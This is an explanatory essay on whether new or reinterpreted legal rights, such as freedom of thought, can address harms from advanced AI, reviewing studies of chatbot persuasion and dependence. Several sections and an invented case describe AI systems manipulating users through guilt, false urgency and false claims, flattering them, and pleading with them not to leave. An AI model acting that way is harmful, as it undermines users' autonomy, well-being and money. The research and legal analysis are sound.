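# New legal rights or reinterpreted old ones for harms from advanced AI

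## What a legal right does and how new ones arise

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for advice, work and company, and some of these systems can harm them in ways that the drafters of older laws did not have in mind. A system can manipulate users by deceiving them, or by exploiting their biases and vulnerabilities, to bypass their reasoning. Users can also come to depend on a system, and long use may weaken what philosophers call epistemic autonomy, the ability to form and revise one's own beliefs based on reasons and evidence.

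Lawyers disagree about how the law should respond to harms from advanced AI. Some want new rights, such as "neurorights", which would protect the brain and mind against technology that records or alters brain activity. Chile amended its constitution along these lines in 2021. Others think that freedom of thought, privacy and other long-standing rights already cover most of the harms, if judges interpret them in light of present conditions. One can also argue for leaving rights as they are and regulating the companies, as governments do with medicines and cars. Comparing these options requires some legal terms, starting with "right".

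### The parts of a right

In ordinary speech, "right" covers several different things. The usual way to separate them comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rights* explains his scheme. Its central element is the claim. One person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other owes them a duty to do it. For example, an employment contract gives an employee a claim to her wages, and her employer owes the duty to pay them to her in particular.

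Not every duty is owed to the people it protects. Suppose a statute only requires AI companies to file safety reports with a regulator. The companies have a duty, but a user who suffers harm has no claim of her own under that statute and must rely on the regulator to enforce it.

Hohfeld also named privileges (the absence of a duty not to do something), powers and immunities. A power is the ability to change someone's claims and duties, including one's own. People use a power when they consent, as when a homeowner invites a neighbour in and so waives her claim that he stay out. Online, the power to waive a right can make the right ineffective. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, protects people against important decisions that a machine takes alone, unless they give explicit consent. The international lawyer Yuval Shany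 (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, notes a growing view that consent in digital settings is often a formality.

An immunity is the absence of someone else's power. The US Congress has no power to impose a duty on citizens to kneel daily before a cross. Citizens therefore have an immunity against Congress, and that immunity is a core element of their religious freedom.

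Hohfeld's scheme describes what people owe one another, but the law also has to supply a remedy when they fail to deliver it. The experts on the UN Human Rights Committee monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties. The Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) lists what a state may owe a victim, including an end to the violation, compensation, rehabilitation, a public apology and a change in the law. In the Committee's view, a state that makes no reparation has not met its duty to provide an effective remedy.

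A demand such as "everyone should have a right not to be manipulated by AI" specifies who holds the right but not who owes the duty, what counts as a breach, or what the user gets afterwards. Most of the disagreement about AI and rights is about these three questions.

### Human, constitutional and statutory rights

Rights also differ in how hard they are to change. Human rights belong to every person and usually take legal form in treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. All 46 member states of the Council of Europe have ratified the European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950, and no single parliament can rewrite it. Its optional protocols add further rights, but each state chooses whether to accept them, so a new treaty right binds only the governments that agree to it.

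Someone who thinks a European state has violated the Convention can take the state to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts. The Court's judgments bind the state. Enforcement is weaker under the UN Covenant, because the Human Rights Committee hears individual complaints only against states that have accepted a separate protocol, and its conclusions lack the force of a court judgment. National judges also apply treaty rights where the treaty is part of domestic law. A Council of Europe handbook tells judges to expect people to invoke Convention rights regularly in their courts.

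A constitutional right is part of one country's constitution. Ordinary laws may not override it, and changing it usually takes a special majority or a referendum. Constitutional or supreme courts enforce it, and in many countries they can strike down statutes that conflict with it.

A legislature creates a statutory right by ordinary law and can repeal it the same way, which makes it formally the weakest of the three kinds. Ordinary courts and regulators enforce it. A statute can go into more detail than a constitution would, and legislators can correct it as technology changes. The rights in the GDPR are statutory or close to it, though as EU law they take priority over national statutes. Shany finds that the GDPR differs from a human rights treaty in that it applies only where there is some connection to the EU, it contains generous exceptions, and its drafters do not appear to have intended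 it to have a status comparable to that of human rights. Like consumer law, it mostly concerns what businesses owe to individuals.

### Why most rights bind states, and how they reach companies

*Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law* (Shany, 2023) describes the traditional aim of human rights law as curbing states' abuse of power over the people under their authority. The treaties are still directed at states. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that obligations under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bind states and have no direct "horizontal effect", meaning that they do not apply directly between private parties. This makes it difficult for a user to invoke human rights against an AI company, since both are private parties.

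Positive obligations can make a state answerable for harm done by private parties. A negative obligation requires the state to refrain from violating a right, while a positive obligation requires it to act to protect the right, for example by regulating companies. *Positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Akandji-Kombe, 2007) illustrates the difference with a man who is beaten to death at a demonstration. If police officers kill him, the state has breached a negative obligation. If counter-demonstrators kill him while the police look on, a state with only negative obligations would have violated nothing. Under the case law that the European Court has built up since the late 1960s, however, the state has to answer for failing to act.

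Akandji-Kombe stresses that a private person's act, such as a killing, cannot by itself lead to a judgment against the state. The applicant has to point to a failing by the state, either a missing or inadequate law or the authorities' tolerance of what happened. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employee complained that his private employer had monitored his messages. The European Court of Human Rights found against Romania because its courts had not adequately protected his privacy. The employer was not a party to the case.

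The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) lists the factors judges weigh when deciding how much a state must do to protect the right to respect for private and family life. They look at how important the interest is, whether it touches "essential aspects" of private life, and whether the duty the applicant wants to impose on the state is narrow and precise or broad and indeterminate. Rape and serious violence call for effective criminal law. For less serious acts that harm someone's psychological well-being, civil remedies may be enough, although children and other vulnerable people can expect effective protection. A chatbot's manipulation of an adult would probably count as less serious unless the facts were extreme, so a state that gave the victim a workable civil claim against the company might have done all that the Convention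 requires.

The other way is horizontal effect, which has a weaker and a stronger form. Under the European Convention it is indirect. Akandji-Kombe treats it as entirely a consequence of the state's positive obligations, so the right affects a company only through what the state must do about that company. UN bodies mostly take the same approach. GroJIL's *The Horizontal Effect of International Human Rights Law* (2018) reviews cases involving companies with public functions, in which the bodies attributed the companies' conduct to the state and upheld its duty to regulate them.

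Direct horizontal effect is stronger, because a person can rely on the right itself against the company. South Africa's constitution, for example, binds private persons where the nature of the right and the duty permits. A UN committee's general comment on business activities (United Nations, 2019) notes that individuals in some jurisdictions already have direct recourse against businesses for violations of economic, social and cultural rights. Under direct effect the company is the defendant and may have to pay, whereas under indirect effect the state is the defendant and the company is affected later, if the state changes its law or its courts change their approach.

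Shany doubts that the indirect model constrains technology firms much, because they operate globally and may depend little on any one state. That worry is fair for a small country but weaker where a government controls access to a market the firm wants. The GDPR, for example, applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it.

Constitutional rights are harder to use against private AI companies in the United States because its constitution generally restrains only government, a principle called the state action doctrine. The ban on slavery is the best-known exception. Congress may not force anyone to worship, but a private company does not violate a user's constitutional rights if its chatbot badgers her about religion. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court also held that the constitution's guarantee of due process does not generally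 require a state to protect people from private violence. An American user therefore has to rely on statutes and the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence.

### Absolute and qualified rights

A state may sometimes lawfully restrict a right even when it clearly applies. The Council of Europe describes qualified rights as those a state may interfere with to protect other people's rights or the wider public interest. The right to private life is the standard example. Interference with an absolute right, such as freedom from torture, can never be justified. Some rights fall in between. The right to liberty, for example, has specific exceptions, such as imprisonment after conviction, but a state may not restrict it just by weighing it against the public interest.

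For qualified rights, courts apply a three-part test. For example, a government that orders chatbot companies to scan private conversations for signs of suicide risk interferes with private life, so it has to justify the order.

The interference must first be lawful, which means it must have a basis in a law that is accessible and clear enough for people to foresee how officials may use it. In *Vukota-Bojić v. Switzerland* (2016), the European Court found a violation because the legal basis for an insurance company's surveillance of a claimant after an accident lacked clarity and precision.

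The scanning order must also have a legitimate aim. It would easily meet this requirement, because Article 8 lists the protection of health among the permitted aims. Few governments fail this test.

The measure must then be necessary and proportionate, which is what most of the argument is about. Judges consider whether scanning finds people at risk, whether a less intrusive measure, such as a prominent link to a crisis line, would do nearly as well, and whether the gain is worth the intrusion on everybody else. They leave states some latitude, which the Court calls the margin of appreciation. It is narrow where an especially important part of a person's identity is at stake and wider where European states disagree.

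The Court weighs interests in much the same way when it decides whether a state has met a positive obligation. It looks for a fair balance between the individual and the community, and it also considers companies' interests, since companies hold Convention rights too. An AI company could object that a rule about what its chatbot may say to users restricts the company's freedom of expression.

Courts do not do this balancing for an absolute right, so the dispute is about whether there was an interference at all. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) treats the right to hold opinions as one that allows no exception or restriction. This would strongly protect someone whom an AI system has manipulated, provided the manipulation counted as interference. But if every attempt to change a person's mind counted, ordinary advertising would violate the right and nobody could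 justify it. Courts therefore have a strong reason to define interference with opinion narrowly, and the right may end up giving complete protection against only a few kinds of influence.

### Four routes from a new harm to a legal answer

When a technology causes a harm that existing law did not foresee, there are four ways for rights to respond.

1. Judges and regulators can apply an existing right as it stands. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which concerned facial recognition, the European Court put the technology through the ordinary Article 8 test and expressed strong doubts that the Russian legislation was clear enough. National courts and data protection authorities do this kind of work constantly.
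2. Judges can also change what a right requires while its text stays the same, which lawyers call dynamic interpretation. Article 8 does not mention the climate, yet in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024) the European Court read into it a duty on states to adopt targets for cutting carbon emissions. The decision belongs to the court or expert body in charge of the text, within limits that states and other judges dispute.
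3. A court or expert body can draw a more specific right, with a name of its own, out of a broader one. In *Airey v. Ireland* (1979) a woman on a low income could not afford a lawyer for her separation case, and the European Court derived from the right to a fair hearing a right to free legal aid in some civil cases, on the ground that Convention rights must be "practical and effective".
4. Lawmakers can enact a new right, as the EU did with Article 22 of the GDPR. Here the decision lies with a legislature, with whoever may amend the constitution, or with the states that negotiate and ratify a treaty.

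These routes overlap, and the same protection can arise through more than one. Shany reports arguments that freedom of expression now includes a derived right to internet access, and also proposals for an independent new right to it. Enactment often begins with soft law, meaning non-binding declarations and guidelines that influence later law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was soft law, and binding treaties followed in 1966. More recently, the UN General Assembly recognised a right to a healthy environment in the same non-binding way. Shany thinks a set of AI rights should also start as soft law, mainly because a binding global treaty looks out of reach for now.

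A reinterpreted or derived right normally keeps the terms of its parent right. If the parent binds only states, so does the new reading, and a user can reach the company only through the state. If the parent is qualified, the new reading must also pass the three-part test. Lawmakers who enact a right can choose its terms, including putting the duty on companies, defining the breach and setting the compensation. But they need votes, and the harm continues while they gather them. Judges can act as soon as someone brings a case, but they have less democratic authority to make new law, which is one reason Shany prefers that representative bodies do it.

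Manipulation, dependence and the loss of epistemic autonomy differ in how easily a victim can prove them and in whether anyone intended them, so there is no reason to assume that one legal route will suit them all. The question is which route fits each harm.

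## Manipulation, dependence and loss of epistemic autonomy: the evidence

Manipulation resembles persuasion, cognitive dependence resembles everyday tool use, and a loss of epistemic autonomy can look like trust in experts. A law that failed to distinguish these harms from the ordinary behaviour they resemble would treat advertisers, calculator makers and doctors as wrongdoers. Choosing a legal route for each harm therefore requires knowing where the harm begins and how good the evidence for it is.

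### Where each harm begins

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats persuasion as any influence that aims to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, and distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the argument survives the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. On the researchers' account, a manipulative attempt wrongs its target even if it fails, because it disregards her ability to decide for herself. They call this "process harm". "Outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt changes what she believes or does, to her disadvantage.

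A court may also want to know what happened in the target's mind. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) borrows a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a decision is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Prunkl concludes that observing behaviour is not enough to detect manipulation, and that someone has to ask users whether they endorse their decisions after reflection. One weakness of the test is that a thoroughly manipulated person may endorse every decision.

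Relying on a tool is harmless until the user loses something she needs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but is no worse off because she has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Judging whether a friend is trustworthy is such a skill, but long division probably isn't. Dependence can also be emotional, in which case the user keeps her skills but finds it hard to stop using the tool.

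A patient who follows her doctor's advice has not lost her epistemic autonomy, even if she cannot check the advice, because the doctor's training and experience give her good reason to trust it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that AI systems, by contrast, lack expertise, judgment and responsibility. The point about expertise is open to dispute. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites Hauswald's argument that AI can function as an authority because the knowledge gap between user and system resembles that between layperson and expert. Responsibility is a clearer difference, since a doctor owes duties to her patient and can lose her licence. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that an AI system deserves trust if it is demonstrably competent, makes testable claims and behaves honestly. Users risk their epistemic autonomy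 when they defer without any such grounds, or no longer revise their beliefs when the evidence changes.

### Manipulation

Chatbots can change political opinions, at least among participants in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. On a 100-point scale, people who had talked to a model agreed with its assigned position 9.4 points more on average than a control group. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

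Most of the persuasive power seems to have come from information. Telling a model to present facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it simply to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate, which makes it harder to call this rational persuasion. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not appear to have caused the persuasion, since one model that was told to make facts up made more false claims without changing more minds. A user can therefore end up with a new opinion and several false beliefs even though nobody set out to deceive her.

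Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot outside a paid survey. People who already talk to a companion chatbot every day may be more willing to do so.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they work. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who had to form a view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some participants read cards with arguments slanted towards one option. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one option and an instruction not to deceive. The rest talked to a model told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one tactic when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8%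 did even when the model had only the hidden goal.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. The two chatbot groups often changed their minds or committed money at similar rates, and appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones. A rule that required proof that the tactics had worked would miss many manipulative attempts.

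These experiments left out companionship, where the aim is often to keep the user talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short chats on six popular companion apps and end each one with a farewell. In 37% of cases the app answered with an emotional tactic, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, replies like these raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally write little after saying goodbye, so even a large multiple may mean only a few extra messages. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect. The tactics also made participants more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would leave the app, which suggests that many would not endorse having stayed.

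Evidence on flattery is more mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became surer that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship and more likely to want to use the AI again than people who used a less flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared a mildly flattering chatbot with no chatbot across 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, from investing to charitable giving. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without it, contrary to what 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted. Even a version that flattered much more did not push people significantly further apart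 than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users extract the useful information and discount the flattery. However, the study tested single decisions about unfamiliar problems, and users may find it harder to discount praise about their own lives after a year of it.

### Dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is the best-known trial of emotional dependence. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke to it and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. People who spent more time using ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less with others and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after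 the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

That result does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Participants chose how long to spend beyond the minimum, and people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was about five minutes a day and most participants had never used a companion app, so the study may be weak evidence about people who spend their evenings with one.

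*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. Nearly two thirds of the sample dropped out, however, and those who stayed may differ from those who left.

Experiments that vary a model's design give stronger evidence that a company's choices can create attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model internally to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions raised every measure of attachment, and the effect was greatest at moderate strength, but users enjoyed the conversations less over time. The researchers point out that excitement also fades in healthy human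 relationships as attachment grows, so this pattern alone does not prove harm.

In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that expressed needs of their own and made them feel responsible for the companion's well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. Participants felt pressure to stay in the relationship or return to it. The interviews cannot show how common these experiences are.

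Experiments have tested whether using AI causes a loss of skills, and their results differ. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey access to GPT-4 for maths practice. A standard chat interface raised pupils' grades on the practice problems by 48%, but once they lost access, they did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. Another version was instructed to protect learning, for instance by giving teacher-designed hints instead of answers. It raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

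The effect can appear quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people, most of whom worked on fractions. Participants practised for about ten minutes with an AI assistant that had all the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

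In the first trial, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems, against 74% in the control group, and skipped more of them. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could pass that filter with the AI's help. The second trial corrected this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it makes them perform worse once they no longer have it.

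Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar subject and write an essay about it, and let a random half of the groups use AI. Students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards, and still scored 3.9 points higher a week later, without AI.

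How people use AI probably explains much of the disagreement. Most AI users in Contractor and Reyes's experiment asked it to explain things, and the gains faded for the few who had it write for them. In the second trial by Liu and colleagues, participants who mainly asked for answers did worst, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Participants in both studies chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons are only suggestive. Workplace evidence is mixed too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones, and another in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI did substantially worse on a test taken without AI.

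None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether adults lose the ability to make decisions about their own lives. They do show that product design and the user's choices both affect the outcome, which would matter to a court dividing responsibility between the product's maker and the user.

### Epistemic autonomy

Sharma and colleagues conducted the largest study of how people surrender judgment to AI in real life. They used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to believe false things, hand over moral judgments, or delegate decisions that depend on their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day.

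About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% in software development. Some users asked Claude who was right in a quarrel and accepted its judgment of their partner's character. Others had it write their messages to a lover and sent them unchanged. Mostly, Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, and it made things up less often.

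The researchers could usually measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom reveals what the user did next. They found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and contrary to their own values in 0.018%. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret something often do not return to report it. The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation alone, so it cannot track how a person's reliance grows over a year. Companion apps may well have higher rates.

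In a separate set of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of approving ratings than average. So did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret. The weakness in Prunkl's test is that people with a distorted picture of the world may sincerely endorse decisions based on it, which also means that many victims will never complain.

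Laboratory work points the same way on a smaller scale. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant, and varied whether its advice was right. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own judgment. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites evidence that adding an explanation can raise trust in an AI's answer even when the explanation is random. In such cases, trust no longer depends on the quality of the advice, whereas trust in a good doctor normally does.

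AI might also narrow the range of views across a society, even if no one in it reasons badly. Most of the evidence concerns creative work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews experiments in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the whole set less varied, and in which brainstorming with AI produced a narrower range of ideas. Evidence on opinions is thin and contradictory. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), opinions stayed most varied in a network made up only of humans, but the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports the reverse for online discussions, where people's own posts were less alike when AI agents took part (average similarity was about 0.30 with them and 0.40 without).

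Conlon and Schwardmann's result could support either side of the argument over whether AI harms the diversity of opinion. Their chatbot drew people with opposite leanings closer together, but it also made participants more accurate on questions with a right answer. People who learn the same facts will agree more, which is not an injury. A claim of harm would have to show that people converged for some worse reason than learning the same facts, and the experiments so far have not shown that.

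### The features that matter to law

| | Manipulation | Dependence | Loss of epistemic autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable wrongdoer | Usually the company that designed or deployed the system | The company in part, because the user's habits also contribute | Often none, especially if the person uses several systems |
| Intent | An aim to sell or retain, seldom an instruction to manipulate | An aim to increase use, rarely to weaken the user | Usually none |
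| Consent | To the service, but not to tactics the user cannot see | Real at first, less free once stopping is hard | Often active, since users ask for the verdicts |
| Injury to one person | Money or time lost; a changed belief is hard to trace | Distress, lost contact or lost skill, if there is a record of how she was before | Clear mainly when someone acts on a false belief and regrets it |
| Effect on many | Small shifts in opinion across an electorate | Weaker skills across a school year or profession | Possibly a narrower range of views |

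Intent is the hardest of these to apply. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but courts do not attribute intentions to a chatbot. If a rule requires intent, courts have to look for it in the company, where they will usually find a wish to keep customers. In the Gemini experiment, a hidden goal led to manipulative replies that nobody had asked for, and a rule requiring intent to manipulate would not cover such cases. Lawmakers could instead base the rule on whether the company knew, or should have found out, what its product was doing.

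Injury to an individual is also hard to prove, because the experiments show effects on groups. An average shift of 9.4 points does not show that any particular voter would have chosen differently. The Centre for Future Generations, in *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, argues that much of the harm is cumulative, so no single conversation or design feature is to blame. It adds that companies hold the detailed data on individual users that could settle many of these questions. A claimant trying to prove what happened to her over a year will probably need the company's records.

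Users may consent to some kinds of AI influence and not others. Someone who agrees to chat with an AI companion has not agreed to guilt appeals at bedtime. But a user who asks an AI what to do every morning has chosen to defer to it, and a state that stopped her would be interfering with how she forms her opinions. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes defer willingly and do not treat this as a harm in itself.

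### An invented case

The following case is invented. Jana, who is 38 and has no history of mental illness, lives alone in an EU country. In January she signs up for a companion chatbot from a US company and accepts terms stating that she is talking to an AI whose answers may be wrong.

The chatbot praises her judgment and takes her side in a quarrel with her sister, whom she then sees less often. When she says goodnight, it tells her how lonely it will be. In March she tries to delete the app, and it pleads with her to stay. In May, during an intimate conversation, it tells her that it could remember her properly if she moved to the paid tier. She upgrades, at €20 a month, and has paid €160 by the end of the year.

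By autumn she consults the chatbot before every decision. She turns down a promotion on its advice. Before a national election she asks it how to vote. It recommends a party that fits what she has told it about herself and gives four claims in support, one of which is false. She votes for that party.

The company's engineers trained the chatbot to produce long conversations and sell subscriptions. Nobody at the company wrote the farewell messages or told the chatbot to favour a party, but the engineers knew from internal tests that the messages kept users in the app.

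In late December a friend persuades Jana to stop. She sleeps badly for weeks and finds even small decisions difficult. She regrets the subscription and the promotion, but she still thinks she voted well.

Her chat history would prove the flattery, the pleading and the sales pitch, and her bank statements would prove the payments. It would be harder to prove that the chatbot caused her to turn down the promotion, since she might have done so anyway. A doctor could document her sleeplessness as an injury, but the company would point out that she chose to use the app every day. She has no loss to show from her vote and no complaint to make about it. If the chatbot gave 100,000 other users the same recommendation, it may have affected the election, but none of them would have a loss to show either.

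## Reinterpreting freedom of thought and opinion

Among existing human rights, freedom of thought and freedom of opinion come closest to a right against manipulation. They protect the mind directly, and no state can justify interfering with them. No court has settled what counts as interference, so it is unclear whether these rights help someone whom an AI system has manipulated.

### The texts and their absolute protection

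Article 18(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights begins: "Everyone shall have the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion." The rest of the paragraph concerns religion and belief, including the freedom to practise and teach them. Article 19(1) reads in full: "Everyone shall have the right to hold opinions without interference." Article 9(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights opens almost exactly as Article 18 does, and adds the freedom to change one's religion or belief.

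Lawyers infer that freedom of thought and opinion is absolute from where the drafters put the exceptions, since none of these provisions uses the word. Both treaties let states restrict the manifestation of religion or belief, and the Covenant also lets them restrict expression, but neither has an exception for what happens inside a person's head (the forum internum). The Covenant also forbids states to suspend Article 18 in a public emergency. Freedom of opinion has a weaker textual basis in Europe, because the Convention places it within freedom of expression, which has a list of exceptions.

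The idea that the law should protect the inner person as well as the body goes back to the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the late 1940s. Nasseri's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human* reports a lecture on that history by Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar in Hamburg and a leading figure in reviving the right to freedom of thought. Charles Malik, the Lebanese delegate, wanted this protection because he had seen propaganda and authoritarian states reshape what people believed. In Bublitz's reading, the delegates agreed that states could not balance freedom of thought against other interests, but left open what it covered. Sjors Ligthart, a Dutch scholar who has debated the right with Bublitz for years, doubts that the drafting records prove the delegates agreed on this.

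### Why courts have hardly used the right

Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, reported to the UN General Assembly in *Freedom of thought* (2021) that more than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought. Yet he found only one case in which the UN Human Rights Committee had arguably applied the right. In *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), the authorities offered a political prisoner better treatment and a better chance of parole if he took an oath to obey the law. The Committee considered the scheme coercive.

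Judges can usually rely on a right that is easier to apply than freedom of thought. Shaheed notes that the Committee has twice found a violation of freedom of expression and then thought it unnecessary to consider freedom of thought. The European Court of Human Rights did something similar in *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999), where the applicants had undergone forced "deprogramming" to rid them of their religious beliefs. Bublitz attributes much of this pattern to freedom of thought being an absolute right. Rollnert-Liern (2026) reports Bublitz's argument in *Reconfigurando la libertad de pensamiento ante el impacto de las neurotecnologías*. A judge who applies an absolute right has no room to weigh the facts of a hard case, so judges try to keep cases outside it.

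The European Court has treated even pressure on someone's inner beliefs much as it treats interference with qualified rights. In *Mockutė v. Lithuania* (2018), psychiatrists had pressed a patient in a locked hospital to change her beliefs about meditation. The Court found a violation because the interference had no basis in law and so failed the first step of the ordinary three-part test. It also accepted that psychiatrists may try to correct beliefs that create a clear and imminent risk of dangerous acts.

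### The elements Shaheed proposed

Shaheed's report was the first attempt within the UN to set out what freedom of thought contains. He proposed four elements:

1. Nobody may force a person to reveal their thoughts.
2. Nobody may punish a person for their thoughts, including thoughts that others have only inferred.
3. Nobody may alter a person's thoughts in an impermissible way.
4. States should foster an environment in which people can think freely.

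The third element matters most for AI. Shaheed divided impermissible alteration into coercion, which uses force or threats; modification, which acts directly on the brain; and manipulation, which works through a person's psychology. The drafters of the Covenant had agreed that coercion did not include moral or intellectual persuasion, so he needed a way to tell manipulation from persuasion. He suggested considering in each case whether the person freely consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, whether whoever exerted it was exploiting greater power, and whether there was harm. Harm may not be essential, because an influence that undermines someone's rational decision-making may violate the right even if it steers them towards something good.

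These factors suit chatbots fairly well, since users seldom consent to hidden tactics and companies know far more about users than users know about them. Shaheed did not say how much weight each factor should carry or how many must be present. His closest example from the courts was a Spanish Constitutional Court ruling that political microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor messages to individuals, threatened "ideological freedom".

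The fourth element, a government's duty to create good conditions for thinking, could in principle help people who have become dependent on a system or lost epistemic autonomy without anyone manipulating them. But Shaheed reported the serious objection that this duty also gives governments a pretext for deciding what those conditions are, which some would use to justify propaganda and re-education.

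Shaheed asked the UN human rights system to clarify the right, preferably through a general comment, which is how the Human Rights Committee interprets the Covenant. The lawyers Susie Alegre and Aaron Shull were still recommending a general comment in 2024. They added factors that fit companion chatbots particularly well, such as how long the exposure lasts, whether it targets personal vulnerabilities, and whether the person can refuse in practice.

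### The 2025 joint declaration

In October 2025, four officials with international mandates to protect free expression issued a *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They represented the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The declaration describes an absolute right of individuals to form opinions free from manipulation and from interference they have not consented to. In the officials' view, AI intrudes on that right wherever it undermines human autonomy or creativity.

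They also argue that governments should require companies to assess how their systems affect human rights at every stage of development, with particular attention to people whose opinions are more easily manipulated. Companies should have to reduce the harms they find and help remedy them. Under this reading, the right would give states with jurisdiction over AI companies a more definite duty than before.

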